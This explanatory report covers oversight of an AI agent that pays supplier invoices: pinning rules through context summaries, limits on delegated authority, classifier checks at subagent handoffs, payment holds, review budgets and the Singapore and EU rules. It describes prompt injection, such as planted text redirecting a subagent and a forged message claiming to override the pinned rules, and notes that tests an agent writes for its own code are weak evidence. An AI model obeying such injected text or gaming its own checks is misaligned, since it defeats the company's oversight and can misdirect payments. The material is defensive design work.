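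| Time | "This approval lapses at noon" | A timer in the payment system |

Even an enforced constraint can stop applying when one agent hands work to another. The second agent may use a different password or harness, and if it runs on a different model, that model may contain knowledge the company kept out of the first one. Labels on data can also disappear when an agent summarizes the data, unless the harness copies the labels from all of the source data to the summary.

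### Keeping the rule outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in a part of the context that the harness doesn't summarise. In Chen's tests, a rule in a preserved system message lost none of its effect, while violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in stored memory. For rules that arrive during a run, Chen instead had the harness copy them word for word into the context after every summary. This "pinning" used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions.

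Pinning works only if the rule is short enough to quote and the agent knows who may change it. A message that falsely claimed to replace the pinned rules raised violations to 17%, and labelling the rules as the operator's reduced this only to 10%. Genuine changes to the rules therefore need a channel that outsiders can't write to.

A system that pins rules must also identify which ones to pin. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate register. It captured 90% to 95% of them, and the agents then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of test questions. This step took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. The register covers only users' messages, so it would miss a rule the agent found in the finance manual. The company also needs a way to remove the packaging hold after the manager confirms the replacement, or the agent will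 keep refusing to pay.

A longer summary helps too. When Chen allowed 300 words instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%, though the summary took up more of the context.

### Limiting the second agent's authority

A second agent should have no more authority than the agent that gave it the work. Otherwise an agent that is only allowed to read invoices could get one paid by asking another agent to do it. Li and colleagues propose that each delegated permission state the agent, task, scope, budget, expiry date and the authority it came from. Software would check the permission before each critical action. Li and colleagues haven't tested this part of their proposal.

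The principle isn't enough by itself to stop the packaging payment. If the first agent may pay any registered supplier up to £5,000, the second can inherit exactly that authority and still pay the £1,840 invoice. The manager's hold has to reduce the first agent's authority before the second agent inherits it, for instance by removing the supplier from the list of accounts the first agent may pay.

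This remedy requires someone to set the scope of separate credentials for each agent. If the scope is too narrow, work stops until a person widens it. Li and colleagues address concerns about rigidity by reserving strict checks for critical steps, such as deleting files, disclosing data or delegating work. They also concede that many vague instructions can't be turned into exact permissions and must be left to human judgement.

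### Checking work when it goes out and when it returns

Handoffs are a particular difficulty for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier relies on user messages to judge what the user has authorised, but when the main agent, or orchestrator, passes work to a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would be. If the accounts agent tells a subagent to "pay all matched invoices", a classifier that sees only the subagent's context would treat this as the manager's own request and would not see the hold on the packaging supplier.

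Anthropic runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, because the classifier can still identify the instruction as the orchestrator's choice at that point and block it. A second check reviews everything the subagent did before its results go back to the orchestrator, since planted text may have redirected the subagent partway through. If this check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them. Both checks require extra model calls, and the second runs too late to stop a payment, so payments still need their own gate.

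The check at delegation also works only if the classifier still has the manager's condition. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks actions that cross a boundary stated in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", but compaction can remove that boundary. For actions that must never run, the user can write a deny rule, which blocks them before they reach the classifier, even if the user appears to want them.

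A permanent ban on paying the packaging supplier would be too strict, because the manager expects to pay eventually. A hold in the payment system that only the manager can release fits better. If the agent forgets about the cartons and requests the payment, the hold stops it. The manager has to remember to release the hold. The agent also still needs the four-field record, because without it the agent may tell the supplier that the £1,840 is on its way.

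## Matching oversight to the constraints in place

Once the payment system holds every payment to the packaging supplier, nobody needs to check whether the agent remembered the damaged cartons, as somebody would if the manager had only told the agent to wait. Enforced constraints can save people this work, but each kind of constraint leaves different things to check at different times.

### What people can check, and when

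The table gives the earliest practical point for each check. The company should repeat the checks in the first column whenever it changes the model, the tools or the permissions.

| Kind | Once, before deployment | At each action | Only over a workflow | Only afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution | Which tools, keys and network addresses the agent has, and whether forbidden calls fail | Whether the amount and account are within the limits | Whether permitted calls add up to a forbidden result, such as a £12,000 invoice paid in three parts | Harm from permitted calls, such as paying for goods that turn out to be faulty |
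| Behavioural | Whether the coded rule agrees with clerks' decisions on old invoices | Whether this invoice matches its order | Whether the agent changed the amount after the match | Whether the agent used good judgement where no exact rule applied |
| Knowledge | What the model can recall or work out, with and without its tools | Almost nothing | Whether an account number appears in anything the agent read | Knowledge that shows up only in an unusual case |
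| Information access | Who can write to each source, and whether planted test data gets out | Whether the recipient may read the message | Which sources influenced the message | What outsiders could infer from months of the agent's behaviour |
| Time | Whether timers, counters and expiry dates work | Whether the approval is still valid | The order of steps, and running totals | Duties the agent never carried out, such as a missing ledger entry |

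A reviewer mainly needs the agent's settings and a test copy of the payment system to check an execution constraint. But someone has to see the other payments to the supplier to notice that the £12,000 invoice was paid in parts.

A behavioural constraint usually requires more context. Whoever checks the match needs the original invoice and order, not just the agent's summary.

Knowledge constraints leave very little to observe while the agent works, so nearly all the useful checks come before deployment.

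To oversee limits on an agent's access to information, the overseer needs a record of the sources behind each message. An email offering to buy cartons at £1.12 each looks harmless unless the overseer knows the price came from a competitor's record.

Checking time constraints requires a clock and a record that the agent can't edit. Missing steps are the hardest to notice. If an agent makes a payment but doesn't enter it in the ledger, for example, the omission won't trigger an alert unless software compares payments with ledger entries.

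A company that buys an agent may struggle to find out whether it can make these checks. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly showed how agents reach outside systems through tools, and 37 clearly showed what records agents leave. Only six clearly showed where someone could stop an action, four showed whether the checker was independent of the agent, and two showed how to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and undocumented controls may exist. Still, a buyer should ask about stopping and recovery before signing a contract, since the documentation probably won't cover them.

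### When a constraint can replace a review

Unlike a stated constraint, an enforced constraint can replace review of the actions it rules out. Suppose the company tells the agent to pay only accounts in the supplier register, and the agent makes 400 payments a month and breaks this rule in 1% of them, or four a month. Better wording might reduce that to 0.1%, or about one payment every ten weeks, but a clerk would still have to check all 400 payments each month to find it. If the payment system blocks payments to unregistered accounts, the clerk no longer needs to check for them.

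The company might decide that one bad payment every ten weeks is tolerable and stop checking. That can be reasonable, but it means accepting a risk that may grow with the next model update.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It tells companies to prefer fixed limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. It also recognises that fixed rules don't suit every risk. For example, harmful text can take so many forms that a model may detect it better than a rule.

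A constraint can replace oversight only for the actions it rules out. For example, refusing payments to unregistered accounts doesn't prevent the agent from overpaying a registered supplier or using the bank's website instead.

Clerks no longer have to check the account on 400 payments, but somebody has to check each change to the register. That is worthwhile if there are only a dozen changes a month, but each check matters more, because one wrong entry could misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

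### Constraints that help or hinder each other

The account check becomes much stronger if the company also controls what gets into the register. Suppose only clerks can edit it, and they confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier. A forger then can't get an account approved simply by emailing new details. The account check is still needed because, without it, the agent could copy an account number straight from a forged invoice, however accurate the register was.

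A matching rule and a cumulative spending limit also work well together. The matching rule blocks a £900 invoice with no order behind it, but it allows five £900 invoices that split one job. A limit on each supplier's monthly total catches the split but could let a single fake invoice through. With both in place, someone trying to steal a large sum would have to create matching orders and spread them over several suppliers or months, which gives reviewers more chances to notice.

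Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a related design in one of IMDA's case studies. Its payroll agent works under a credential that covers one monthly cycle and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Salaries and bank details stay in protected hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. A prompt injection therefore can't make the agent reveal an account number, and the cap limits any overpayment to roughly the size of the margin. The case study shows that the combination is practical, but it gives no error rates to indicate how well it works.

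Other constraints conflict. If the company hides suppliers' emails from the model that plans payments, that model can't follow a rule to query any invoice where the supplier seems to be pressing for quick payment. For an agent that sends money, it is probably better to hide the emails and have a clerk read them when a payment needs approval.

### A full design for the accounts agent

Reviewing all 400 payments at two minutes each would take the accounts team about 13 hours a month. Suppose 28 of them are over £2,500 and another 12 go to new suppliers or changed accounts. Reviewing only those 40, at five minutes each, would take a little over three hours.

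The second choice is defensible if software outside the model enforces the following rules:

- The agent has no shell, no password for the bank's website, and no tool for editing purchase orders or the supplier register.
- The payment system pays a supplier only at its registered account, and holds the first payment to a new supplier or changed account.
- It compares the original invoice with the order, and holds the payment if they disagree or if the company has already paid the invoice.
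- It holds every payment over £2,500, and any payment that would take a supplier over a cumulative limit.
- A manager's approval covers one amount and one account, and lapses if the bank details change.
- The agent can draft emails to suppliers, but only a clerk can send them.

The agent would still have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so for payments nobody reviews, these rules have to be the reliable check Meta requires. The design doesn't depend on a knowledge constraint, because the payment system would refuse an outdated account number whether the model remembered it or made it up.

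Oversight will take more than three hours in total. For example, the rules might also hold 20 ordinary invoices a month, for reasons such as an unexpected delivery charge, and the agent might draft 20 emails. The team should also examine a random sample of the payments that went through without review.

| Work | Items a month | Minutes each | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve large payments and payments to new suppliers or changed accounts | 40 | 5 | 3 h 20 min |
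| Resolve other held invoices | 20 | 5 | 1 h 40 min |
| Check and send emails | 20 | 2 | 40 min |
| Examine a sample of the remaining 340 payments | 30 | 5 | 2 h 30 min |
| Total | 110 | | 8 h 10 min |

Reviewing every payment and email would take 14 hours a month, so the design saves about six hours. It also gives clerks more time for the payments most likely to do serious damage.

The design would still miss some bad payments, such as a fake £900 invoice for which a dishonest employee has raised a matching order. It would also miss a bill for goods that only half arrived, unless the matching rule uses delivery records.

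Sampling is good at finding mistakes that keep happening. If 20 of the 340 unreviewed payments are bad, a sample of 30 has about an 85% chance of including at least one. If only four are bad each month, the chance is 31% in one month but 89% over six. The clerk also has to recognise the bad payment, and by then the money has gone.

Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, lets an agent handle 60% of its IT support tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. Dayos considers this safe because the agent's actions on these tickets, such as password resets, are reversible. They are only partly reversible, since revoking access that a reset gave to a stranger doesn't undo what the stranger has read. Payments are even harder to reverse, so the accounts agent needs a limit on losses between audits.

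A cumulative limit of £2,500 per supplier over 30 days would hold the third of the five £900 invoices, after £1,800 had left the account. But it would also hold the packaging supplier's second £1,840 invoice of the month. The company could raise the limit for regular suppliers according to what they usually bill, though a dishonest regular supplier could then take more before anyone noticed. An overall ceiling like Terminal 3's would help if the losses were spread over many suppliers. Each week, the team could set that ceiling at the value of the invoices due plus a small margin.

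Reviewing all 400 payments may still be worth the 13 hours once, in the first month. If clerks find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three payments in 400 are bad. Six months of samples would cover only 180 payments, and finding no bad ones among them would still be compatible with six in 400. Both figures assume that clerks recognise every bad payment they see.

These calculations also help decide when to raise the £2,500 threshold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes expanding what an agent may do only where there is evidence of limited authority, failure detection, safe recovery and human control. Neither a better model nor a few clean samples alone would meet that test.

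### How developers and companies oversee agents

People who use agents for their work seem to rely more on instructions and final checks than this design does. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work. Some kept lists of forbidden actions, but most controlled the agent mainly through prompts, and several felt they had little control over what it did.

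Dhanorkar and colleagues sort oversight work by when it happens rather than by whether it concerns an action or a workflow. But the developers made workflows easier to oversee by dividing them into small tasks they could test separately, which probably explains why they felt little need to monitor the agent. Their approach would be a poor guide to overseeing today's agents on day-long tasks.

The developers also used shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The first two shortcuts are reliable only if there are checks that the agent can't influence. If a separate program compares each action with the plan, the developer can learn much more about what the agent did by reading the plan. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code are weaker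 evidence than tests that someone else wrote.

A larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that companies are removing approvals faster than they are adding limits (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Seventy percent said they now let AI take decisions or actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed to know how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

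Removing an approval is reasonable if an enforced constraint has made it unnecessary. But in a survey by Illumio, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, defining exactly what an agent may do ranked last among main controls (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). About a quarter of respondents named it as one of their top two. The other three-quarters may still have such limits, and containment from outside the agent, which can also be an enforced constraint, ranked near the top.

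The audit question was about individual actions, so a company could answer yes and still not notice that five payments were related. A complete log helps people oversee a workflow only if someone links its entries.

### What Singapore and the EU ask for

IMDA's framework, which is guidance, not law, comes closest to treating actions and workflows separately. It recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. For workflows, it recommends testing the whole sequence of steps before deployment and watching for abnormal sequences afterwards. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

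The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes an arrangement in which a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The accounts design, which leaves 340 payments unreviewed, fits that arrangement.

IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything without checking. This measure is harder to interpret when enforced constraints are in place. If the payment system blocks most bad payments before a clerk sees them, even an attentive clerk will reject very few. A better test would be to plant known errors and see whether the clerk catches them.

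The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers must design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system "in a safe state". For the accounts agent, this means that a stop must not fall between a payment and its ledger entry.

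These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. An agent that screens job applicants falls into the first group, while one that pays supplier invoices probably falls into neither.

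Article 14 refers to the system and its output, and doesn't distinguish single actions from workflows, so a recruiter still has to decide what to oversee. If an agent filters applicants in three stages and the recruiter checks only the final shortlist, the recruiter can reject anyone on it but won't see the good candidates the agent dropped at the first stage.
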